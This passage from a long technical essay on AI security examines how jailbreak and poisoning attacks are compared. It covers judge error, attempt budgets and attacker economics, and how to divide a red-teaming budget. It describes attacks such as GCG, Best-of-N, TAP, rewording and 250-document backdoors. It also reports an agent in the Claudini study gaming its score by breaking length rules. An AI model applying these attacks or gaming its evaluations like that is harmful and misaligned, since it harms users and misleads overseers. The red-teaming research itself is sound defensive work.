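| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation falls from first place to last. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

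The fiction template and GCG tie under keyword matching. GCG leads by 21 points under the classifier, and the template leads by 11 points under the Qwen3 judge. A researcher could therefore report a tie, a win for optimization or a win for the heuristic attack, depending only on which judge they chose.

The Qwen3 judge is probably the best of the three, but nobody checked its accuracy in this experiment. It ranked persuasion first, which is doubtful because the same model also wrote the persuasive prompts. On one target model, it gave full marks to the best persuasion response for each of the 50 requests, and somebody should have checked that result by hand.

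A poor judge can produce a tie even if it treats all attacks alike. Let $\alpha$ be an attack's true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is then

$$R = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

For two attacks $A$ and $B$ with the same $t$ and $f$, subtracting gives

$$R_A - R_B = (t-f)(\alpha_A-\alpha_B).$$

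A judge that recognizes 80% of successes and wrongly counts 40% of failures as successes turns a real lead of 50 points into a reported lead of 20. If the judge's verdicts are random, it counts successes and failures as successes at the same rate, and every pair of attacks ties.

Judges that err differently on different attacks can also hide a real tie. Chouldechova and colleagues give a calculated example with two target systems, but the arithmetic is the same for two attacks. In both cases the true success rate is 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The first is higher because the judge correctly identifies more of the successes and also miscounts more of the failures as successes.

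Such differences are likely, because attacks change the style of the responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that small changes, such as to a response's style, could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million responses and found discrepancies of up to 25% for particular attacks.

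*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with people. Of 6,642 responses that one judge had counted as successful jailbreaks, human labelers found only 1,437 harmful. (The paper prints the percentages beside these counts the wrong way round.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The sample left out everything the first judge had scored as safe, including the plain refusals that most judges handle well, so it makes judges look worse than they are on ordinary output. But a comparison of attacks depends heavily on responses that some judge has flagged.

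### Unequal numbers of attempts

Researchers reported in 2023 that sampling a chatbot's answers under many randomness settings beat GCG by 89% to 31% on a Llama 2 model. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the sampling attack kept the most harmful-looking of 392 responses per request, while GCG was judged on one response, to the last of its 500 suffixes. They suggest scoring GCG on 392 of those suffixes instead.

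Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B by giving both the same limit on responses. At first, the fiction template got one response per request and succeeded 32% of the time, while rewriting got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded 64% of the time. They then allowed each attack at most five responses, which left rewriting with a single search. The template's success rate rose to 66%, and rewriting's fell to 16%.

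This doesn't show that the template is the better attack, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its responses, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. If every request had the same 32% chance per attempt with the template, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded 85% of the time. The actual rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

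Repeating a request can also succeed without any jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge, whereas a single attempt had scored 0% under all three. Under the Qwen3 judge, repetition did better than all eight jailbreaks, none of which had scored above 30% on this model.

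More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes are independent, they add up over repeated attempts just as real successes do. If the Qwen3 judge had scored all 100 responses, an error rate of 0.7% would have been enough to produce the 50% result with no real successes. An informal reading of the responses put the success rate at about 42%, so this probably isn't what happened, but the reader used no written criteria.

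Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that, in one comparison on a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested. After the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of its positive verdicts that are right), Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction is crude because it assumes each success rests on a single flagged response. With a precision of 20%, ten independent flagged responses would include at least one real success 89% of the time. The researchers therefore advise collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Hughes and colleagues read the flagged responses themselves, so their Best-of-N results are less vulnerable.

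Testing attacks at a single budget can't settle which is stronger, because the same limit weakens some attacks more than others. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares attacks that unfold over a whole conversation, first with their original budgets and then with tighter ones. Three attacks that restart or backtrack after a refusal succeeded much less often with the tighter budgets, while Crescendo, which moves toward its goal in small steps, was comparatively stable.

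### Attempts that are all the same attempt

Giving each attack the same number of attempts helps only if the attempts differ. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared Best-of-N's random character changes with a fixed template that presents the request as a coding task. They allowed 100 attempts for each of 100 requests, but found that some of the attempts were repeats.

To estimate success for smaller budgets, they used all the stored attempts. Suppose a request has $M$ stored attempts, of which $k$ succeeded. The chance that $N$ attempts drawn at random from these include at least one success is

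$$1-\frac{\binom{M-k}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}},$$

and the estimated success rate is the average of this chance over all requests.

The fraction of draws that contain no success is the number of ways to draw $N$ failures divided by the number of ways to draw any $N$ attempts. If a request succeeded in 5 of 100 attempts, a random draw of 10 of those attempts would include at least one success about 42% of the time.

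The formula is exact for the stored attempts, but it applies to an attacker only if that attacker's attempts would vary in the same way. Best-of-N sent 100 different prompts per request, while the template sent the same prompt 100 times. The target model was set to choose its most likely answer every time, with a fixed random seed, so the template's 100 responses differed only through tiny numerical variations caused by how the server grouped its calculations. Each response looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

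Zhang and colleagues turned on random sampling for both attacks and reran the whole experiment. As a check, they also recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median over requests and dividing it by the number of attempts. With sampling on, this ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main experiments. A low ratio can have an innocent explanation, such as a filter that returns the same refusal whenever it blocks a prompt.

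The check would also be useful for Nguyen and colleagues' 100 repeats. They list a fixed random seed, which would normally make identical requests return identical answers. The answers evidently varied anyway, because the keyword score rose from 0% to 100%, but the paper doesn't report how much they varied. This problem doesn't affect He and colleagues, who try each fixed template once and don't count repeats as further attempts.

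### Success rates near 100%

If every attack succeeds almost every time, the experiment can't show which is stronger. One hypothetical attack might have a 5% chance of success per attempt on every request, and another a 50% chance.

| Attempts per request | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100% |

A researcher who reports only the last row will call this a tie, although the weaker attack needs 20 attempts on average and the stronger one needs two. Easy requests can also make unequal attacks look tied. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 "harmful" requests without any attack. If one attack gets answers to two of the remaining ten and another gets answers to eight, their success rates are 92% and 98%. These rates look similar, even though the second attack worked on four times as many of the requests that the model didn't already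 answer.

Zhang and colleagues' two attacks nearly tied after 100 attempts on an undefended Llama 3.1 model, where the coding template succeeded on 95% of requests and Best-of-N on 89%. On a single attempt, their success rates were about 50% and 11%. The near tie disappeared when the researchers added a defense that makes the model assess each request before answering. The template then reached 67% and Best-of-N 3%.

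Lenient judges can also make unequal attacks appear tied. Six of Nguyen and colleagues' eight attacks scored between 90% and 100% on Vicuna-7B by keyword matching, but between 6% and 100% under the Qwen3 judge. Attacks also tie when they all fail, which is equally weak evidence of their relative strength.

### What a fair comparison has to report

Chouldechova and colleagues, Beyer and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues largely agree on the remedies. Combined with the check for distinct responses, they come to roughly this:

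- A written definition of success, which says whether a response must actually help or only avoid refusing.
- The judge's error rates for each attack separately, measured against human labels. Beyer and colleagues consider about 100 hand-checked responses a manageable minimum for a new attack.
- Success at several budgets, with calls to the target, calls to other models and computation counted separately. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) keeps each attack's published settings, so its budgets differ, but it plots success against the number of tokens used per query.
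- The result of sending the unmodified requests as many times as the attack was allowed to try.
- The number of distinct responses, and the success rate of a single attempt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) makes a similar distinction between finding a jailbreak that works once, which is easy, and proving that it works reliably, which is expensive.
- The model's settings and the exact code. Beyer and colleagues got success rates from 71% to 85% for GCG on one model by varying details that a careful researcher might reasonably set either way.
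- The uncertainty of the difference between the attacks.

The last item is a particular problem for ties. If two attacks each succeed about half the time on separate samples of $n$ requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}.$$

When two attacks each succeed about half the time and each is tested on 100 requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 770 requests per attack, and the usual jailbreak collections contain 100 to 500. Testing both attacks on the same requests and comparing them request by request usually narrows the margin. Still, many published ties show only that the experiment was too small to find a difference.

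Attacks with similar success rates can also break different requests. When Zhang and colleagues put a standard safety filter in front of the model, Best-of-N succeeded on 16 of 100 requests and the coding template on 13, a difference well within chance. The two attacks had only six successes in common, so a defender who tested with either one alone would have missed at least seven of the 23 vulnerable requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even different settings of one attack family, PAIR, break different requests.

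Meeting the whole standard would take substantial resources, and Beyer and colleagues present the case against requiring it. Small collections let researchers with little computing power test ideas quickly, and they are adequate for detecting large effects. Image generation also advanced rapidly despite flawed measures of quality. This is a reasonable defense of experiments that find one attack far ahead of another, but it gives little support to findings of a tie, because showing that two attacks are about equal requires precise measurement.

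### Which ties survive

Experiments on image classifiers and poisoning avoid the worst of these problems, since researchers know the correct label and don't need a judge. The result for rotated photographs holds up well because ten random changes did more damage than 200 gradient steps, used less computation, and produced accuracies far from both 0% and 100%. The tie between BetaPoisoning and two-level optimization also seems sound, though only for linear classifiers with small training sets. Square Attack's near-perfect record on undefended networks is weaker evidence that it matches gradient attacks, because almost any competent attack succeeds against them.

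The most informative jailbreaking test, by He and colleagues, allowed up to 20 calls to each target and used a strict judge. The table shows success rates on 100 requests. In each "rewording" attempt, a small language model rewrites the request once, and random character changes are added. This is a stripped-down version of the researchers' own attack.

| Attack | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
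|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code templates | 86% | 76% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 33% | 36% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 60% | 31% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Rewording | 83% | 66% | 49% | 70% | 57% |

On the two open models, stock templates clearly beat TAP, an elaborate search. He and colleagues had already found this with a different judge and different requests, so the result probably doesn't depend on either. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, TAP beat the templates, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro both did too badly to compare. The templates date from 2024, and developers may since have trained their models to resist them.

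Rewording did much better. It matched TAP on GPT-5 and beat it on the other four models, while calling the attacking model about a fifth as often on average. So with equal access to the target, a simple attack can still match a complicated one on newer models if it generates new wording instead of reusing a published prompt. However, a stronger attacking model might help TAP more than it helps rewording, and the test included no gradient attacks.

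## What the ties imply about attacker cost and capability

Some simple attacks match complicated ones, which helps support the conclusion that more people can attack a model than a threat model built around gradients assumes, but that conclusion also needs premises the ties don't supply. The ties don't show that defenders can ignore sophisticated attacks, or that a defense is secure once it stops the crude ones.

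### More people can attack

The argument has three premises:

1. A crude attack achieves what the attacker wants on this particular system.
2. It needs less of something that most would-be attackers lack, such as access to the model's parameters, expertise or processors.
3. Some of the people who lack it want to attack.

If all three are true, a threat model that requires gradients leaves out real attackers.

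Premise 1 doesn't require a tie. If a stock prompt works on 40% of requests, a person who can only paste it in still gets those answers, even if an optimized attack works on 90%. The argument needs a reliable success rate for only one attack, so the measurement problems that undermine many published ties matter less here. But that rate has to measure whether attackers get what they want, and instructions for a fraud are useful only to someone who can carry it out.

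Premise 2 fails surprisingly often, because an attack can be simple to design and still need something scarce. For example, BetaPoisoning and the synthetic patterns that make photos unlearnable take seconds to compute, but both need control over a large share of the training data. Planting a backdoor with 250 documents, however, is simple, and many people could do it.

The phishing pages and planted web instructions described earlier are good evidence for premise 3. They don't show how many of the people who could attack will, which depends on what an attack costs and earns.

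### Work factor and the profit rule

The work factor, the effort needed to break a system, is easy to calculate for a password. There are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possible passwords of four lowercase letters. Someone who types one guess every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all, while a program that tests a million per second takes less than half a second. So the work factor depends on the attacker's equipment and how fast the system accepts guesses.

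Nobody can count the possibilities this way for a language model, because the attacker is looking for a mistake whose location and size are unknown. In practice, a measured work factor is the work required by the easiest attack found so far, and it can drop suddenly when someone finds an easier one. This happens in cryptography too. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on it that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack lowered the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million, without any change to HAWK itself.

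Whether a given cost deters an attacker depends on what success is worth. Suppose an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and brings the attacker $V$ if it succeeds. Attacking is profitable on average if

$$pV > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad V > \frac{c}{p}.$$

If each attempt costs $c$ and independently succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who repeats the attack until it works spends $c/p$ on average. The work factor in money is then the lowest $c/p$ among the available attacks.

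*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a typical year, even though many attacks on them are possible. A dog's name may occasionally open its owner's bank account, but a criminal who attacks a million people has to find a million dogs' names. Suppose each name costs $1 to find, and one name in 10,000 opens an account worth $2,000. The average return is 20 cents per name, so the criminal loses 80 cents per person, even though almost anyone could carry out the attack.

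The rule predicts less about attackers who don't want money. *Schneider on Security* notes that motivation or passion can substitute for funding, and a government may value a success at millions of dollars. Raising the cost of a success from $2 to $200 wouldn't much affect a passionate attacker or a government.

### Why defenders can't ignore strong attacks

Attackers often pick the easiest attack that works, and it is often a crude one. This would justify ignoring stronger attacks, since nobody would bother to use them, but only if the crude attack stayed available, and a competent defender will try to remove it.

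The following numbers are invented to show what happens then. They include the attacker's time.

| Attack | Cost per attempt | Success per attempt | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prompt | $1 | 50% | $2 |
| Rewriting with a second model | $2 | 40% | $5 |
| Gradient search | $20 | 50% | $40 |
| An expert's custom attack | $2,000 | 80% | $2,500 |

If the defender blocks the stock prompt completely, the lowest cost of a successful attack rises from $2 to $5. The patch adds only that $3, no matter how often the stock prompt used to work. It stops attackers who value a success at between $2 and $5, while those who value it more switch to rewriting.

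Suppose 700 people initially find it worthwhile to attack: 100 value a success at $2 to $5, 400 at $5 to $40, and 200 at more than $40. Blocking the stock prompt stops 100 of them, and blocking rewriting as well stops another 400. Blocking only rewriting, or only gradient search, would stop nobody. The number of attackers a patch stops therefore depends on what else the defender has fixed.

The defender gets the full $3 once the stock prompt's success rate falls to 20%, because the prompt then costs $5 per success, the same as rewriting. Lowering the rate further brings no benefit until rewriting also becomes more expensive.

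If two attacks tie, requiring nearly the same resources per success, a defender who blocks only one gains almost nothing. Something like this may already have happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the 2024 code templates now mostly fail but simple rewording usually works.

A patch can help by more than the gap between the attack it blocks and the next-best attack. It may fix a weakness that several attacks share, which makes all of them harder. It may also push attackers to another company's model, which helps the company that made the patch but not the public.

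People who argue for ignoring strong attacks are right that defenders should stop the cheap ones first, because money spent on stopping gradient search is wasted while the $2 prompt still works.

### Whether most applications need a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial attacks. They think that attacks on models are rare in most businesses, that robust models are expensive and less accurate, and that other measures often reduce the risk for less. Their argument doesn't depend on crude attacks matching optimized ones.

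They support this with a simpler version of the earlier break-even calculation, which assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that all errors cost the same. If $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up and $q$ the share of inputs that are attacks, the robust model makes fewer errors when

$$qA > z.$$

If the standard model is 95% accurate ($A = 0.95$) and attacks make up 1% of inputs ($q = 0.01$), the robust model's accuracy has to stay above 94.05%. Training the robust model can also reportedly take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If this adds $D$ to the cost of each prediction and an error costs $e$, the robust model is worthwhile only when $e(qA-z) > D$. In this example, a robust model that gives up half a percentage point of accuracy ($z = 0.005$) is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 222 times $D$.

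Raff and colleagues would rather reduce $q$ by other means. A company can require a credit card at sign-up, or retrain regularly so that attacks stop working. It can also audit a random sample of predictions to estimate $q$. In one of their cases, a fraud in China, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys, which would make the face-recognition model much less important.

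This is good advice for a company that has other checks in front of its model, but the result changes if errors on attacked inputs cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a bank approves a fraudulent loan.

Raff and colleagues also accept that attackers adapt. If a company attends only to standard security and accuracy, they write, an adversarial attack will eventually be the easiest way in. They recommend planning for robustness in the long term, and say it should be a priority for governments, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build on. They also found a case where little besides robustness would have helped, because attackers could study the antivirus product Cylance on their own computers, find text that its whitelist trusted, and add that text to malware.

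Raff and colleagues' assessment of poisoning looks too optimistic for companies that train language models on text from the whole web. They put the probability of a poisoning attack at about zero and recommend cryptographic signatures to reveal whether anyone has altered the stored data. A signature can't reveal poisoning that happened on a public web page before the data was collected, and 250 such pages may be enough to put a backdoor in a language model. However, their assessment is about the average company, which doesn't train models on that kind of data.

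### What a failed crude attack proves

A crude attack that succeeds proves a defense weak, but how much a failure proves depends on how good the attack is at exposing weak defenses. Suppose a share $\pi$ of defenses are sound, and the attack breaks a weak defense with probability $d$ and never breaks a sound one. Then the chance that a defense is sound, given that the attack failed, is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-d)}.$$

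Suppose one defense in ten is sound. If an attack exposes 90% of the weak ones, its failure against a defense raises the chance that the defense is sound from 10% to 53%. If the attack exposes only 20% of the weak ones, the chance rises to 12%.

For published defenses, $d$ may be close to zero. Designers usually try the standard crude attacks before publishing, and they redesign or drop a defense that fails. Most published defenses have therefore already passed these attacks, whether or not they are sound, so readers learn little from seeing them pass again. This would explain why so many of the twelve language-model defenses described earlier passed their designers' tests and were then broken by adaptive attacks.

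An operator can still learn from a failed crude attack that people who have only that attack won't get in, so in the invented example a success now costs at least $5. Reporting this as security would be a mistake, but a low-value service may need nothing more.

### Finding an attack and copying it

The costs in the table are for using an attack that already exists. Someone also has to find it, which may cost far more but happens only once. If finding an attack costs $F$ and each use costs $c$, then $n$ uses cost an average of

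$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

Anthropic estimates that the HAWK attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage fees to find, develop and verify. If an attack that cost this much to find were used a million times, the cost would be 10 cents per use. Someone who copies a published attack pays none of it. A threat model that includes the cost of inventing a public attack therefore overestimates attackers' costs, perhaps by a factor of thousands.

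Some attacks can be reused more than others, which spreads the cost of finding them further. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims from attacks that need effort for each one. An attacker who has to work on each victim separately needs some victims to be far more valuable than average and must be able to identify them. Reusing a jailbreak template takes very little additional work, since the same text can disguise thousands of requests. If a GCG suffix is optimized for a single request, the attacker has to compute a new one for the next request, which costs about $3.50 in processor time by the earlier estimate.

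Publication also helps defenders, because they can test and train against the attack at almost no cost. The finder therefore has limited time to recover the investment. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 to find and earns $1 per use, and the finder can use it 500 times a day. The attack has to keep working for 20 days to break even. A company that retrains its model every quarter probably leaves enough time for this, but if the company blocks the attack after a week, the finder loses $6,500. Quick fixes can discourage people from looking for new attacks, but not from copying existing ones, because a copier profits from the first day.

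### Which capability is scarce

An attack needs several resources, so making one of them cheaper helps only if the attacker didn't have enough of it. In jailbreaking, computing power is rarely what attackers lack. Halving the price of processors wouldn't help an attacker who can already afford a full GCG run but doesn't have the target model's parameters. GCG needs those parameters to run directly on a closed commercial model, and the company won't sell them.

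Limiting what attackers know about a model protects it less than their lower success rate suggests. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge, and they conclude that far fewer attacks are viable in practice. By the profit rule, a 33% success rate makes each success three times as expensive, which many attackers can afford if they are free to try again. Keeping the parameters secret therefore works much better when retries are also limited.

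Such limits affect some attacks much more than others. If a new account costs $5 and the provider suspends it after ten suspicious requests, each attempt costs an extra 50 cents. That adds $1 to the cost of a template that needs two attempts and $500 to the cost of a Best-of-N attack that needs 1,000. For random search against an online service, the main constraint is usually the number of queries allowed, although a sizable minority of companies in the industry survey allowed enough.

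In poisoning, the scarce ingredient is usually control of data or devices.

Skill matters most when the attacker has access but no public attack works. This is usually the case with a new chatbot whose developers have trained it to resist all the old templates. Anyone can open an account, but finding a new way to disguise a harmful request takes skill. AI is also changing how easily attackers can get skill faster than it is changing their access to anything else an attack requires.

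### What AI agents do to the price of skill

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of human labor has held back cyberattacks, because there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. Suppose it takes $200 of a person's time to check whether a company has leaked a usable password, and the chance of finding one is 1%. If a break-in is worth $10,000, the search returns $100 on average, which is less than it costs. If an AI agent can do the same search for $5, the attacker makes an average profit of $95, although the company's security is no worse than before.

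Recent events in ordinary computer security fit this account. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on attackers who use AI agents. The agency had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining freely available red-teaming tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC thinks good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents were faster, searched more thoroughly and learned from their failures immediately.

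Agents don't always choose sophisticated methods when they could. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four leading developers had reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The profit rule predicts this for a skilled attacker with an easy way in, but it is weak evidence about what agents would do against a well-defended system. The NCSC also described the current tools as noisy and easy to detect, so its account could be missing quieter attacks.

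Agents can also develop better attacks on models. The agents in *Claudini* achieved a 100% success rate for white-box prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. Two independent runs against OpenAI's safety model produced quite different algorithms, and both beat the existing methods. The researchers found little fundamentally new in any of these algorithms. The agents mostly combined parts of published attacks and adjusted their settings, which a competent specialist could have done, though evidently none had.

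In each run against OpenAI's model, the agent tested about 100 versions, each limited to $10^{15}$ operations. At the processor speed and price assumed earlier for GCG, all 100 tests would cost less than a dollar. That excludes the agent's own usage, which probably cost much more. But the main thing missing before was a person's time and expertise, which the agent supplied.

Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss on its practice task to 0.12 when it began with a library of 33 published methods and their results, but only to 2.12 when it began with just GCG and an internet connection. So once an attack is published, copying it takes almost no effort, and the next attack is easier to find. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Claude on the same task, so a company can't keep this skill from attackers by closing their accounts.

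In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent rewrite entire attack programs instead of individual prompts. After each change, the agent received the attacks' scores on a fixed test and a record of which examples had failed. On models the agent hadn't used during this process, the resulting programs succeeded 17 percentage points more often on average than the strongest existing method. The gain was up to 16 points on frontier models that earlier attacks had rarely broken.

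These results weaken Tramèr and colleagues' doubt that anyone could automate adaptive attacks, though they don't settle the question. *Claudini* cites a 2025 benchmark in which the best agents broke 75% of image defenses written as exercises but only 21% of those from real research. The agents in *Claudini* itself designed general algorithms and didn't study the weak points of a particular defense.

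The human supervising an attack may need little specialist knowledge. The researcher who supervised the HAWK attack had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mainly gave advice about managing the project. Checking an attack can be harder than finding it. The model that found the HAWK attack also found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That took the model a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

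As with HAWK, the attacker can run most attacks on AI models and look at the result. That makes these attacks well suited to agents, but an automatic score can still be misleading. Late in one of the *Claudini* runs, the agent stopped finding real improvements and began to game its score, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and by trying many random seeds. The score improved greatly, but the attack did no better on new targets.

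Easier access to expertise doesn't remove an attacker's other constraints. The *Claudini* algorithms need gradients, so they can't run directly on a model whose parameters are private. An agent also can't give an attacker control of a company's training data without breaking in. Threat models that rely on attackers' lack of expertise need revising first, particularly those for open-weight models, where an attacker already has the parameters and can make as many attempts as the hardware allows.

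## How to divide a red-teaming budget for alignment

AI agents make expertise cheaper for defenders too, but a developer still has to decide how much to spend on simple attacks, automated search and experts. The right split depends on what the developer wants from the red team, which may be a list of failures to fix, an estimate of how often the model will fail in use, or evidence that a safeguard holds against people who try to break it.

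### What the money buys

A developer looking for failures to fix should judge a red-teaming method by how many new failures it finds per dollar, because a failure found by luck needs fixing just as much as one found by gradient search.

To estimate how often a model fails, a tester has to randomly sample prompts that resemble real use. If 3 of 10,000 such conversations go wrong, the failure rate is probably near 0.03%. Optimized attacks can't provide this estimate because they search for prompts on which the model fails. Crude sampling is therefore the right method for this purpose, even when the tester can afford optimized attacks.

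Evidence that a safeguard holds is the hardest to get, because most weak attacks fail even against weak safeguards. Random attempts give a loose upper bound on the share of all possible attempts that would succeed. If that share is $p$, then $n$ random attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so a tester who sees no success in $n$ attempts can be 95% confident that fewer than $3/n$ of the possible attempts work.

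*AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, shows how loose that bound is. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known tricks on each of four commercial models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, defined as combinations that work on at least about three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cyberattacks. It found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still work. FAR.AI's toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were a fair sample, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

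### A budget of $100,000

Suppose a developer has $100,000 to spend on finding failures and allocates it in steps of $10,000. Each step can go to broad sampling, which uses stock templates, random variations and ordinary prompts, or to adaptive search, which uses an AI agent that learns from each response. The table gives invented numbers for how many new failures each further $10,000 would find.

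| Spending on the method | Broad sampling | Adaptive search | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $10,000 | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| Second $10,000 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Third $10,000 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth $10,000 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fifth $10,000 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The developer does best by spending each $10,000 on the method that will find the most new failures. The money goes to sampling at first, then increasingly to the other two methods. Of the $100,000 total, $30,000 goes to sampling, $40,000 to adaptive search and $30,000 to experts, and this split finds 71 failures. Spending everything on sampling would find only 38, and dividing the money equally between adaptive search and experts would find 40.

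This assumes that the three methods find different failures, but in practice they overlap. That is a reason to do the cheap work first, to avoid paying an expert to find what a script would have found.

### Why sampling and fixed lists run out

No developer has such a table in advance, but it's possible to estimate the next entry from the results so far. Suppose failure $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$ on each random prompt. After $n$ prompts, the expected number of new failures on the next one is

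$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

Every term shrinks as $n$ grows, and the terms for common failures shrink fastest, so sampling finds the common failures early and then mostly finds them again. The tester doesn't know the $p_i$ but can count $f_1$, the number of failures seen exactly once. Its expected value is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing by $n$ gives almost the same sum as before, so the tester can use $f_1/n$, called the Good–Turing estimate, to estimate the chance that the next prompt finds a new failure.

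For example, a tester runs 10,000 prompts at 5 cents each, and 12 failures turn up exactly once. The next prompt has a 0.12% chance of finding a new failure, so each new failure costs about $42. If only six failures have turned up exactly once after 100,000 prompts, that cost has risen to about $830. An expert who charges $150 an hour and finds a new failure every five hours costs $750 per new failure, so the developer should now switch to the expert.

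The calculation needs a rule for when two failures are really the same one. FAR.AI compares the building blocks of two jailbreaks, leaving out any that all the jailbreaks contain, and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either. If ten equally good jailbreaks have an overlap of $\rho$ between every pair, its method counts them as

$$\frac{10}{1+9\rho}$$

distinct jailbreaks. With an overlap of 0.8, the ten count as 1.2. With an overlap of 0.1, they count as 5.3. A red team that is paid per jailbreak has every reason to hand in the first kind of list.

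Fixed lists of attacks also become less useful because developers can block or train on prompts that have circulated widely. FAR.AI expected exact copies of public prompts to do badly for this reason, so it mostly built new prompts from the ideas behind them. If a model resists the attacks on an old list, that may show only that its developer has seen the list. An old list is still worth running after every update, because it costs little and catches old failures that return.

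Fixing the weaknesses that one list of attacks finds also may not help much in other domains. FAR.AI's expert-built attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Random and expert attacks built from the same parts

FAR.AI also compared random search with human expertise more directly than most studies do. It collected 67 building blocks for attacks, such as personas, encodings and invented earlier turns of a conversation. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer combined them by hand into 500.

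| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if any exist |

An expert attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5 and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the expert attacks revealed little more about where those models were weak than the random attacks did, since the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain. A developer who only wanted to know which domains needed work could have stopped after the random search. The expert attacks were more useful for showing how bad the problem was, because more of them worked in three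 or more domains. The prices cover only the random search, not the red-teamer's time.

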